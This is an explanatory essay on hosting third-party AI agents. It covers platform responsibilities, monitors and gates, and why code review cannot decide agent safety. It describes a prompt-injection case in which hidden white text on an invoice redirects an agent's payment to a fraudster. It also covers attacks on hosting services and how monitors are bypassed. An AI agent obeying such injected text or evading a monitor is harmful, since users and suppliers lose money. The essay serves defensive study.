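# Running agents that others wrote: what a platform can guarantee about operator-supplied agent code

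## What it means to bring your own agent

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and uses tools to act on the replies. The program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a next step, such as a database search. The program runs the search and sends back the result, and the loop continues until the model requests no more steps. Several cloud companies now rent out machines to firms that need somewhere to run their agents. The customer uploads an agent, and the cloud company starts it, keeps it available and charges for the computing time.

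Red Hat (2026), which sells business software built on open-source projects, calls its version of this service "bring your own agent", and the name also fits similar services elsewhere in the industry. Whoever controls the machines runs programs that someone else wrote, often alongside other customers' programs, and may never have read any of the code.

### The parties and the parts

The platform runs other people's agents on machines it controls. The operator supplies an agent to the platform and is responsible for it. The user is a person or firm that gives the running agent tasks or data. The model provider is the company whose language model the agent calls, and it may not be the platform. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports direct code deployment* (2025) describes AgentCore Runtime, the agent hosting service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as "framework and model agnostic".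 (A framework is a ready-made library for writing agents.) One party can also have more than one role. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both operator and user, and Microsoft both hosts agents and sells access to models. Microsoft warns customers that connecting their hosted agents to certain outside models is "at your own risk".

Suppose a small software firm, the operator, sells bookkeeping help to other businesses. Its clients, the users, upload the invoices they receive. The firm's agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier in a database, calls an outside company's model to work out what the client owes and to whom, and submits the payment. The agent runs on a cloud platform. The suppliers have no contract with the platform or the operator, but their income depends on what the agent does.

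This agent has several parts, which come from different people and companies. The firm's developers wrote the code, which runs the loop. People outside the firm wrote most of the dependencies, the libraries the code uses for tasks such as reading PDF files or querying databases. The instructions tell the model, in ordinary prose, what its job and limits are. The model calls go over the network to a system that may be outside the control of both the operator and the platform, and its provider can replace or retire it without any change to the agent's code. The tools are functions the model can call through the program. In this agent, one searches the supplier database and another submits a payment. The credentials are the passwords and keys the agent needs to use the database, the payment service and the model. Memory is whatever the agent keeps between requests, such as a conversation, a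 payment awaiting a person's approval, or a note that a supplier changed banks in March.

An agent can be very small. The sample in Microsoft's *What are hosted agents?* consists of a connection to a model, a short paragraph of instructions and one tool, which returns the date and time in a given time zone. The invoice agent is built the same way, except that one of its tools moves money.

### What the operator hands over

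The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and decides which files, memory and network connections each program may use. A container is a running program together with its libraries. It has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. As Anthropic explains in its advice on deploying agents securely, a flaw in a shared kernel could let code escape a container, whereas a flaw in a virtual machine's kernel does not directly expose the host. A platform starts a container from a file called a container image, and a Dockerfile contains the instructions for building that image.

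Operators on AWS can submit either a container image or a zip file. AWS's *Get started with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime direct code deployment* specifies that the zip file contain Python code and its dependencies and be at most 250 MB compressed. Google Cloud accepts source files, a Dockerfile, a container image, an agent object from a programmer's interactive session, or a link to a Git repository (a store of code that keeps every past version). With a link, the operator names a branch, a tag or an exact commit, and the platform fetches the code. Google's example names the branch "main". A branch changes whenever a developer adds to it, so the code the platform receives depends on when it fetches it.

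In return, the platform supplies the parts that depend little on the agent's purpose. Microsoft's *What's New in Hosted Agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) lists them for a service then in public preview: a separate sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) for each session, persistent storage, an identity the agent can present to other services, and a record of its activity. Microsoft had also just added an optional filter that checks users' prompts before they reach the agent and the agent's responses before they reach users.

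Red Hat's offering goes furthest in leaving the agent unchanged. "The agent stays yours," Red Hat promises, and the platform adds controls around it without changing its code. The demonstration uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people reach through WhatsApp, Slack and similar channels. By default, OpenClaw has little isolation, access control or logging of tool calls, so Red Hat adds a layer for each. When Red Hat set out the plan, the sandboxed containers were a finished product, the gateway that controls access to tools was a developer preview, and the scheme for issuing each agent a cryptographic identity was still to come. Red Hat's customers also tend to run the software on their own infrastructure, so the "platform" and the "operator" may be two departments of one company, but the platform department is still running agents it didn't write.

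### Where the agent runs

An operator can also run the agent on its own servers and rent only the sandboxes it acts in. *AgentBay* (2025) describes a platform that provides sandboxes, each in its own virtual machine, to which the customer's "external agent" sends work. AgentBay's designers take responsibility for the sandbox and leave the agent's logic, including its resistance to manipulation, to the customer. If the invoice firm worked this way, its instructions, payment keys and client records could stay on its own servers, and the platform would receive only the agent's commands. When the platform hosts the whole agent, its machines hold the instructions, keys and records and also run the agent's loop.

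Red Hat makes a similar distinction in a survey of more than twenty sandboxing products. Some products sandbox the entire agent. In others, the platform runs the agent's loop and sends each tool action to a disposable sandbox. In the rest, the agent runs unconfined on the operator's infrastructure, and only the code it generates is isolated. Here, bringing your own agent means that the operator's own loop runs on the platform.

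A service does not count as bring-your-own-agent if the platform supplies the agent program and the customer only configures it. In the service that Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* describes, Google provides the software that runs the agent loop, and customers choose data sources, tools and network permissions. Google still has to contain whatever code the model writes, but it knows the program around the model because Google built it.

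Some arrangements are in between. Under AWS's *Instances* option, AWS runs the agent on machines inside the operator's own AWS account. LangChain, which makes agent frameworks, offers a hybrid in which the agent runs in the operator's cloud and LangChain's software manages it from outside. In these setups, a rogue agent runs alongside fewer other customers' systems, but it may have easier access to the operator's other systems.

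### From upload to deletion

Suppose the invoice firm chooses AWS and uploads its agent as a zip file. A developer packs the code and its libraries into the file, puts it in Amazon's file storage, and sends a request that names the zip file, the file to start, the network setting and an "execution role", the bundle of AWS permissions the agent will hold while it runs. The code has to respond at two web addresses, one for tasks and one for health checks. AWS does not prescribe what the code does between receiving a task and answering it.

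Somebody must also install the agent's dependencies. On this route, the operator installs them before uploading. With a Git link, Google installs them from a list in the repository. Microsoft offers both options. Installing a package can run code from that package, so a platform that builds agents for its customers may run strangers' code before the agent serves any users.

AWS then records the configuration as version 1, which nobody can change, and creates an endpoint (an address that directs callers to that version). When a client uploads an invoice, AWS starts a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel) for that session alone. AWS's *microVMs* also describes a newer start-up method, in which AWS boots the agent once in advance, takes a snapshot when the agent first reports that it is healthy, and restores that snapshot for each new instance.

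The agent extracts the text of the invoice and sends it to the model along with the firm's instructions. The model returns a request for a supplier lookup, and the agent's code runs the query and sends back the record. The model compares the bank details and returns a request for a payment of, say, $1,840, which the code submits with the firm's credentials. A session can last at most eight hours and, by default, ends after fifteen idle minutes. AWS then destroys the microVM and wipes its memory, so any data the agent needs in a later session has to be stored elsewhere.

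Operators update existing agents more often than they add new ones. Each change to code or settings creates a new version, and the default endpoint moves to it automatically. Endpoints that the operator created for testing or production stay on their current version until the operator moves them. If a new version causes problems, the operator can point an endpoint back at an old one. With the snapshot method, existing sessions continue on the old version until they end, so two versions of the invoice agent may be paying bills at the same time.

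Fully removing an agent takes several steps. In AWS's sample code, one command deletes the agent and another deletes the uploaded archive. Neither affects the keys that the payment service and the outside model provider issued to the firm, which keep working until someone cancels them.

### Where the harm comes from

A malicious operator submits an agent to do damage. The invoice firm might be a front that copies its clients' bank details, or its agent might ignore invoices and probe the machine it runs on. Security researchers have tested such attacks on real services. The cloud-security company Wiz uploaded a malicious container to Replicate, a platform for running AI models, and used it to execute code on Replicate's infrastructure. In June 2025 GitGuardian, which specializes in leaked credentials, submitted a malicious repository to Smithery, which hosts tool servers that agents connect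 to. The build process exposed a credential with excessive permissions. With it, the researchers could have run commands on most of some 3,000 hosted applications and collected the keys their clients sent. Smithery fixed the flaw within days, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Neither service was hosting agents in the strict sense, but both ran packages submitted by strangers, as an agent platform must.

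Carelessness is more common. Red Hat describes an agent that charged $4,000 to the wrong customer's account, using credentials that gave it access to every account. Nobody noticed until Monday. Red Hat names no victim and sells the remedy, so the story is best treated as an illustration. The evidence on how agents handle memory is better. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that ship with container deployments. Of the 265 that need to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it when the process restarts and 41.5% when a new container replaces the old one, as happens in a routine update. The systems are all public projects built with one framework, LangGraph, and commercial operators may do better.

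For the invoice agent, the opposite problem, an incomplete record of what it has done, is more expensive. Frameworks can resume an interrupted run from saved state, but they may repeat a step that had already finished. If the platform stops the agent just after it submits a payment and before it records the payment, the restarted agent may pay the supplier twice. Mastouri and colleagues count 87 systems that act on the outside world and can resume or retry in this way. They could not determine from the code and deployment files whether a repeat would be harmless, because that requires testing the running system.

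The platform provider can also be careless. Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could use an agent deployed on Google's platform against its owner by exploiting the broad permissions the agent received by default.

Finally, an agent written in good faith by a competent operator can still do harm. Anthropic names two causes, model error and prompt injection. In model error, the model makes a mistake such as misreading a digit or confusing two suppliers with similar names. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions that someone has hidden in material the agent reads, so the attack requires no change to the operator's code. For example, a fraudster could send one of the firm's clients an invoice with white text on a white page saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The client, unaware of the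 hidden text, uploads the invoice. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks of this type, in which malicious instructions in data lead an agent to take harmful actions.

Each source of harm threatens a somewhat different set of people.

| Who needs protection | Malicious operator | Careless operator | Hijacked or mistaken agent |
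|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Attacks on build machines, the kernel and internal credentials | Intruders who enter through outdated libraries | Attacks from inside, by whoever steers the agent |
| Other customers | Theft of data and keys across shared machines | The same intruders, if the boundary fails | The same attacks, if the boundary fails |
| Operator | None needed | Lost records, surprise bills, liability | Misuse of its credentials and its name |
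| Users | Copying of invoices and bank details | Double payments; one client's data shown to another | Money sent to a fraudster; leaked invoices |
| Outsiders | Fraud, spam or network attacks from the platform's addresses | Wrong or repeated charges | Suppliers left unpaid; unwanted messages |

Real cases can fit more than one column. In Red Hat's story, the model made an error and the operator's broad credentials turned it into a $4,000 charge. Either fault alone probably would not have caused the charge. The platform may also be unable to tell which column a case belongs in. If the invoice agent sends $1,840 to an account it has never paid before, the operator may be stealing, a developer may have loaded last year's supplier table, a line of white text may have misled the agent, or the supplier may have changed banks. In all four cases, the network traffic looks like the same encrypted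 request to the payment service.

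## What a platform can promise about code it did not write

In the invoice example, the platform cannot tell from the agent's traffic whether it is seeing a theft or a supplier's change of bank. It can still make some promises about the agent, a few of which hold even if the operator is a thief.

### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement the platform can keep true for every agent it runs, given stated assumptions. "Every" is the demanding part. A platform that takes uploads from strangers does not know which program will arrive next, and an operator can swap a harmless version for a harmful one overnight. The statement therefore has to cover any program the operator might submit, including one that somebody wrote to break it. Let *p* be a program, Runs(*p*) the set of all runs it could have on the platform, and *R* a requirement on those runs. The platform guarantees *R*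 if

$$\text{for every program } p:\quad \text{the assumptions hold} \;\Rightarrow\; R(\mathrm{Runs}(p)).$$

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a guarantee of this form for agents that look for security holes in websites. A monitor checks each network request, file access and program launch against the operator's limits and blocks any that fall outside them. The guarantee holds whatever the model does, even if it has a backdoor or is following an attacker's injected instructions, as long as the monitor works, nobody has tampered with it, and every one of those actions passes through it before taking effect.

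A guarantee's trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers hardware, firmware and software. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on these parts, not that anyone has shown them to be trustworthy. For an agent in a microVM, the base includes the processor and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines.

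Two platforms can offer similar guarantees that depend on trusting very different components. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system for hosting agents on machines whose owner may be hostile. Omega's guarantees depend on its own runtime software and on processors and graphics chips that shield their memory from the rest of the machine. They do not depend on the cloud company's hypervisor or host operating system, so an intruder who took those over could not read the agent's data, as they could on an ordinary platform. Omega does not defend against physical attacks, denial of service or side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing), and a complete statement of a guarantee has to include exclusions like these.

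A prediction is weaker because it concerns one program. If the invoice agent pays the right supplier for all 1,000 sample invoices in a test, that is decent evidence that the same version will handle similar invoices correctly. The test provides little evidence about the next upload, or about an operator who knew what the test would contain.

An operator can also promise good conduct in a contract. A contract can cover matters that no machine can check, and it gives the injured party someone to sue. But it does not stop an agent from copying bank details, and a front company with no assets loses little by breaching it.

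A platform can satisfy every prohibition by refusing to start any agent, but this also blocks agents that would have complied. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which studies gates that check an agent's tool calls before they run, therefore requires that a gate never let a violation through and never block or alter a run that complies.

### Three kinds of requirement

Requirements differ in what it takes to prove that a program has broken them. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) defines three kinds of requirement for programs that an AI assistant submits to a gatekeeper, and the definitions apply equally well to uploaded agents.

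A prohibition requires that the program never do some particular thing. Pérez-Acle's example is opening a safe. For the invoice agent, it might be connecting to an address outside an approved list. If *B*(*p*, *t*) means that program *p* does the forbidden thing within its first *t* steps, the requirement is

$$\forall t\;\; \neg B(p,t).$$

A log that ends with the forbidden connection proves a violation, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it.

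Confidentiality requires that the program's output not depend on a secret. Suppose the program receives one of two secret memos and everything else stays the same. The report it publishes must then read the same in both cases. If Out(*p*, *h*) is everything *p* publishes when the secret is *h*, the requirement is

$$\mathrm{Out}(p,0) = \mathrm{Out}(p,1).$$

For the invoice agent, the secret could be what one client pays for paper and the output whatever another client sees. The formula compares two runs, so a reader generally cannot tell from the log of a single run that the program has violated it.

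Response requires that every request eventually get an answer. If *A*(*p*, *n*, *t*) means that *p* has given a valid answer to request *n* within *t* steps, the requirement is

$$\forall n\; \exists t\;\; A(p,n,t).$$

An invoice that has waited an hour may still get its answer in the next minute, so no finite log proves that the answer will never come. The formula also doesn't require the answer to be good, so an agent that answered "received" to every invoice could satisfy it.

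### What a monitor can enforce

Here, a monitor observes the steps of one run and can stop the run before a forbidden step. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control file access work this way. Schneider worked out which requirements such a monitor can enforce in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

The monitor has access only to the current run, so whether a run meets the requirement must not depend on other runs. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot rely on later steps to repair a violation. Once a partial run breaks the requirement, every continuation of it must break the requirement too. And because the monitor has to act at some definite point, every run that breaks the requirement must do so after finitely many steps. Computer scientists call requirements that meet these conditions safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never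 happens. Prohibitions are safety properties, but confidentiality and response requirements generally are not.

In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file yet. Once it has, the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send a message.

The memory can be more elaborate. Ray considers a cap on the total an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day, which requires one counter per recipient per day. Suppose the cap for the invoice agent is $5,000 and the agent has already paid a supplier $3,600 today. Another $1,840 would bring the total to $5,440, so the gate blocks the payment, whether the request comes from a thief, a bug or a legitimate second invoice.

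No procedure can tell from the code, for every program, whether it will ever break such a rule. As Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider explain in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), the monitor can still enforce the rule by intervening when the forbidden step is about to happen. Their example is a program that might write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts.

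The gate does need to recognise a forbidden action. It can add up payments exactly, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes interpretation. A gate that relies on a fallible classifier for this will let some violations through or block some harmless emails, and probably both. Ray applies a standard result from statistics to show that, for any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule using the same information can beat.

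A monitor is also useless if the program can bypass it. Schneider requires that the monitor detect every relevant step, that it be able to stop the program, and that the program be unable to alter it. Detecting every step is difficult because there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". A platform therefore cannot rely on checks inside an uploaded agent's own code, such as an approval step in its framework, because the operator controls that code and can open a network connection without calling the framework.

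The monitor must also be somewhere it can read what it is checking. David and colleagues point out that kernel checks can limit where an agent connects but do not reveal what kind of web request is inside an encrypted connection. A payment cap therefore needs a gateway that handles the request unencrypted.

A monitor still cannot enforce some prohibitions. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends out a resource it cannot take back. When a program reports that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can record the breach but cannot prevent it. The same problem arises when an agent has already copied a password elsewhere.

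A monitor that can only stop a program cannot make it respond. Schneider imagines a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Ray gives a version for agents in which every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate cannot force the confirmation after allowing a payment, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed. A stronger mechanism could hold the payment until the confirmation appeared, if the payment can wait.

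A deadline only partly helps. "No request waits longer than 30 seconds" is a prohibition, because a log can show a request still waiting after 30 seconds. But a platform can't enforce it by stopping the program, because, as Schneider notes of such time limits, the clock keeps running. It can enforce a limit on the program's own steps, because a stopped program takes no more of them. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum, one of Pérez-Acle's examples, limits the computation in each transaction this way, so every transaction ends, though not always with the result its sender wanted.

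An agent can violate confidentiality even when each of its runs is acceptable by itself. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose that in one run a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In another run the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers Thursday. The user is free on both days in both runs, so each offer is acceptable, but the choice of day depends on the secret. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot raise an alarm about this leak.

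Pandey and colleagues also tried this on nine language models. The models approved almost all of the assistant's steps when they checked one action at a time, but flagged the problem when they were given both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems in their survey compares runs. Even comparison has a limit with agents, because a model may give different answers to the same input by chance. It takes many runs to show that the answers depend on the secret, and the result is only statistical.

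A platform can protect a secret without detecting leaks. It can block all outgoing messages once the agent has read the secret, which also blocks many harmless ones, or it can keep the secret from the agent. Hamlen and colleagues describe a file whose existence must stay hidden from a program that can list the folder. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to determine how the program would have behaved without the file. But if the program receives a list that omits the file, it cannot reveal the file, and a program that would have ignored the file runs exactly as before. A platform does the same when it keeps one customer's data out of the microVM that runs another customer's agent. This replaces a requirement about what the agent reveals with a stricter one about what it can reach, which a monitor can enforce.

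### Where AWS draws the line

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* lists five security responsibilities for AWS and seven for the operator.

AWS commits to securing its infrastructure and isolating the microVMs at the hardware level. This commitment is the closest to a strict guarantee because it applies to any agent code: AWS states that the code cannot reach other customers' workloads or escape the virtual machine.

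AWS applies security patches to the operating system kernel for all agents. It patches the language runtime (for the invoice agent, the Python interpreter) only for operators who upload a zip file, because operators who submit a container image choose and package the interpreter themselves. Even for zip files, AWS stops patching a language version once its official support ends, though the old version stays available. A patch can also break an agent that relied on the insecure behavior. AWS advises operators who cannot accept that risk to use a container image, which makes them responsible for patching the runtime.

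The last two AWS items are the security of the network infrastructure and the availability of the service. Availability is a different kind of promise from isolation. AWS can keep its machines running, but the invoice agent may still not respond to anyone. A monitor that checks each run separately also cannot check every availability target. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, count service level agreements among the policies that no property of single runs can express. For example, a limit on average response time depends on all the runs together.

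Four of the operator's seven items concern what happens inside the microVM: the security of the agent's code and dependencies, the commands run in its sessions, updates to container images, and defense against bad input and prompt injection. AWS cannot reliably control any of this because the operator's code is unrestricted there. AWS assigns "everything running within the microVM" to the operator, including any contact with a small server that AWS itself installs in each microVM to manage the session, so responsibility depends on where software runs, regardless of who wrote it. Code that reaches this server can disrupt its own session or open a command line in it, but cannot affect other sessions.

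The other three items are outside that wall. The operator sets the permissions for AWS resources and configures the network, and AWS enforces both. AWS could hardly write these rules itself, because it does not know that the invoice agent needs only one database and one payment service.

AWS does not enforce the remaining item, which is that each session belongs to the right user. If the invoice firm's software sends two clients' invoices to the same session, both clients' data end up in one microVM, even though the isolation has worked as AWS promised. The lack of enforcement looks more like a product decision than a technical limit, since AgentCore can already authenticate end users through an outside identity service.

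AWS also offers a gateway that can filter requests before they reach the agent. AWS warns that a caller who can reach the agent directly bypasses every rule on the gateway, so the operator has to close the direct route. Schneider's condition applies here too, since even a monitor that works perfectly misses any request that doesn't pass through it.

### Six promises about the invoice agent

The table rates promises the platform might make to the invoice firm's clients. "Guaranteed" means that the platform can keep the promise using only its own trusted computing base. "Under conditions" means that someone must also configure or restrict something. "Not guaranteeable" means that no configuration could make the promise true of every agent the firm might upload while still letting the agent do its job.

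| Promise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot read another customer's memory | Guaranteed | The processor and hypervisor block the access, whatever the code tries |
| The agent connects only to approved addresses | Under conditions | Someone must write the list, and all outgoing traffic must pass a filter the agent cannot change |
| The agent pays no supplier more than $5,000 a day | Under conditions | All payments must go through an outside gateway that can read and count them |
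| One client's invoices never affect what another client sees | Under conditions | Each client needs a separate session, and sessions must share no memory or database that the agent can write to |
| The agent eventually answers every upload | Not guaranteeable | The platform can stop the code but cannot make it answer |
| The agent acts in the user's interest | Not guaranteeable | No event that the platform can observe settles whether it did |

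The promise about memory covers direct reading, but not what an agent might infer about its neighbors from timing on shared hardware. Bodea and colleagues also exclude such side channels from Omega's guarantee.

An approved address can still be used for theft. The invoice agent has to reach the payment service, and a fraudster may have an account there. The daily cap applies to each recipient separately, so a thief with ten accounts could collect $50,000 a day. The firm would need a cap on the total as well.

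If the firm promises to keep clients' data strictly separate, its agent cannot use what it learns from one client when working for another, though the firm may want it to. For example, the agent might note from one client's invoice that a supplier changed banks in March. Using that note to pay the same supplier for another client would pass information from the first client to the second.

The platform can promise that within, say, ten minutes of an upload, the client will receive either the agent's answer or a notice that there is none. The platform's own code sends the notice, so the promise depends on the platform staying up and not on the operator's code.

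The last promise is probably the one clients care about most. Even a gateway that could read the $1,840 payment could not check whether the supplier had really changed banks. And only parts of "interest" can be written as a list of forbidden events, since paying an invoice early may earn one client a discount and leave another short of cash. A gateway that enforced the rule "Never pay an account the client has not approved" would have stopped the payment to the fraudster, but it would also delay payment to every supplier that really had changed banks until the client approved the new account. For the parts that cannot be written as rules, clients rely on their contract with the invoice firm.

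## Why reading the code cannot settle the question

No review procedure, however long it takes, can correctly decide for every program in a general-purpose language such as Python whether it will ever attempt a forbidden step. Operators usually write agents in such languages, so this limit applies to a platform that might review each upload and admit only agents that will never attempt a forbidden step, instead of relying on a monitor to stop them. The limit is the same whether the reviewer is a person, a scanning program or a language model.

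### A puzzle followed by a forbidden step

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no procedure does this correctly for every program and input. Suppose one did. A programmer could then write a program *G* that takes a program's code and uses the procedure to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own code. *G* then loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When *G* receives its own code, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the procedure is wrong about *G*.

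Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. Pérez-Acle applies their construction to a gatekeeper who reads code. If the rule is that agents may not connect to unapproved addresses, the argument has five steps:

1. Pick any program *M* and any input *w*. The puzzle is whether *M* stops on *w*.
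2. Write a new program *p* that simulates *M* on *w* internally, without touching anything outside, and connects to an unapproved address if the simulation ever finishes.
3. Then *p* breaks the rule exactly when *M* stops on *w*.
4. Suppose a reviewer could tell, for every program, whether it will ever break the rule. The verdict on *p* would reveal whether *M* stops on *w*.
5. This works for every *M* and *w*, so the reviewer could solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so no such reviewer exists.

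A reviewer can understand every line of a program and still not know whether to admit it. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upward, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and breaks the rule if it finds one that is not. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. The longest test run covered every even number up to 2,000,004 and found nothing wrong, but that does not rule out a larger number that would make the program break the rule.

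Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about behavior. Let *S* be a set of programs in which membership depends only on how a program behaves. If *S* contains some programs but not all, no procedure can decide for every program whether it belongs to *S*. The proof uses a silent program, which runs forever and does nothing visible, and a program *q*, chosen so that exactly one of the two is in *S*. We can then write a third program that silently simulates *M* on *w* and, if the simulation finishes, behaves like *q*. This program behaves like *q* if *M* stops and like the silent program if it doesn't, so deciding whether it is in *S* would also decide whether *M* stops on *w*, which no procedure can do for every *M* and *w*.

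"Never copies bank details" and "pays each invoice once" describe behavior, so Rice's theorem covers them. A reviewer can reliably answer questions about the text of an upload, such as whether it includes a certain library, but generally cannot tell from those answers what the agent will do. The same limit applies if the reviewer is a language model whose answers vary by chance. Pérez-Acle shows that a reviewer that was right at least two times in three on every program could be converted into one that was always right, which the theorem rules out.

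### What evidence can confirm

A platform might accept a reviewer who sometimes reaches no verdict, if every verdict comes with proof. Pérez-Acle models such a reviewer as a rulebook, a fixed procedure that checks a finite certificate for a program. Each check finishes, but the search for a certificate may not.

If a program violates a prohibition, the number of steps it takes to break the rule is a certificate of the violation, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. But no rulebook can supply certificates for all the compliant programs. Since *p* connects exactly when *M* stops, a certificate that *p* never connects would also certify that *M* never stops. If every *M* that never stops had such a certificate, a procedure could solve the halting problem by running *M* while searching for the certificate, because eventually either *M* would stop or the search would succeed.

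No rulebook can certify every program that keeps a secret confidential, or every program that leaks one. Consider a program that receives a secret, 0 or 1, and publishes it if *M* ever stops. It keeps the secret exactly when *M* never stops, so certifying compliance would again mean certifying that *M* never stops. Another program publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it publishes "0" only after *M* stops. If *M* stops, the published report is the same in both cases, since Pérez-Acle's definition ignores timing. If *M* never stops, the report stays blank when the secret is 1, which leaks the secret. Certifying this leak would therefore also certify that *M* never stops.

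The same is true of the response requirement. If a program answers request number *n* unless *M* has stopped within *n* steps, it answers every request if and only if *M* never stops. A program that answers only after *M* has stopped answers no requests if and only if *M* never stops.

A rulebook for certifying compliant programs is sound if it never certifies a program that breaks the rule. Making a sound rulebook longer does not let it certify every compliant program. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook of *n* bits misses a compliant program of about *n* bits. The program contains a copy of the rulebook, searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept for the program itself, and breaks the rule if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would have certified a violator. A sound rulebook therefore has no such certificate, so the program searches forever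 and never breaks the rule.

Pérez-Acle built a version of this program for each of four simple rulebooks, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each version was fewer than 950 characters longer than its rulebook, and no rulebook certified the version built for it. A platform could add the uncertified program to its rulebook as a special case, but the new rulebook would fail to certify another program in the same way.

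### Checking against the clock

Real agents don't run forever, and a reviewer can always find out whether a program will break the rule within *T* steps by running it for *T* steps. Reading the code would be worthwhile if it gave the answer sooner.

It cannot do so reliably for every program. For any checker that claims to be always right, Pérez-Acle constructs a short program *d<sub>T</sub>* that runs the checker on *d<sub>T</sub>* itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes early enough for *d<sub>T</sub>* to act within the limit, its verdict is wrong. Assuming that one program can simulate another with only a constant-factor slowdown, an always-correct checker must therefore satisfy, for large *T*,

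$$\text{time to check } d_T \;\ge\; T/c,$$

where the constant *c* does not depend on *T*.

Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time, while the other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden command.

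In the worst case, a code review that is always correct takes about as long as running the agent in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden step if the agent attempts it. A review that is faster on every program must leave some programs undecided or get some wrong.

### Refusing whatever the reviewer cannot certify

Nothing obliges a platform to admit every compliant agent. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem describes what a gatekeeper can achieve without judging every program correctly. Let *P* be the set of compliant programs, *O* the ones the platform has committed to admit, and *A* the ones it actually admits. The platform keeps its commitments and admits no violator if

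$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when a procedure can decide membership in some set *A* between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper may leave some applications pending forever, it needs only a procedure that eventually confirms each member of *A*. Promising to admit every compliant program makes *O* equal to *P*, and no gatekeeper can keep that promise for the three kinds of requirement above. A platform can easily keep a promise to admit only programs of one simple, recognizable form.

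Linux has used a gatekeeper like this for years. It lets users load small programs into the kernel through a system called eBPF. A component called the verifier checks each program first and rejects it unless it can prove that the program uses memory safely and finishes. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, collected 72 code changes that developers had made to get past the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. Developers on another project had to split their code into seven programs when, in principle, it needed only two.

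A later study, *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026), reproduced 235 rejections and traced 191 to real bugs in the source code. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the fix belonged in the compiler, the setup or, in 12 cases, the verifier. Because the cases came from sources such as bug reports, forum questions and the kernel's own tests, they don't show how often the verifier rejects correct programs in everyday use.

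So refusal works, but it also turns away operators whose agents are safe, and probably more of them as agents become more complex. Pérez-Acle classified every possible toy program with three to five internal states and compared the results with a crude rule that admits only programs containing no forbidden operation. The rule never admitted a violator, but the share of compliant programs it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. The invoice agent is Python code with third-party libraries, and a verifier as strict as the kernel's would probably refuse it and nearly every agent like it. When proofs are supplied with the code, the kernel can accept thousands of safe eBPF programs that it used to refuse, although *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in the component that checks such proofs, some of which could let unsafe programs through.

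As Jia and colleagues explain, eBPF's verifier is meant to catch mistakes by trusted administrators, and Linux has moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs. Researchers kept finding flaws in the verifier, and reading code does not reliably rule out attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. A platform that relied on a verifier to protect it from strangers' uploads would be using an approach that Linux gave up.

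### Requiring a simpler language

The proofs above apply to languages that can express any computation. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests avoiding the problem by building AI systems only from operations already proved aligned and requiring them to always halt. A platform could similarly accept only agents written in a small language with no unlimited loops and no command for contacting unapproved addresses.

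Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted programs as a way to contain a superintelligence, because the hardest problems would require the full power of a general language. That objection barely applies to the invoice agent, because a small language could describe the agent's few steps. A reviewer could then settle many questions about the code that they could not hope to settle if it were written in Python.

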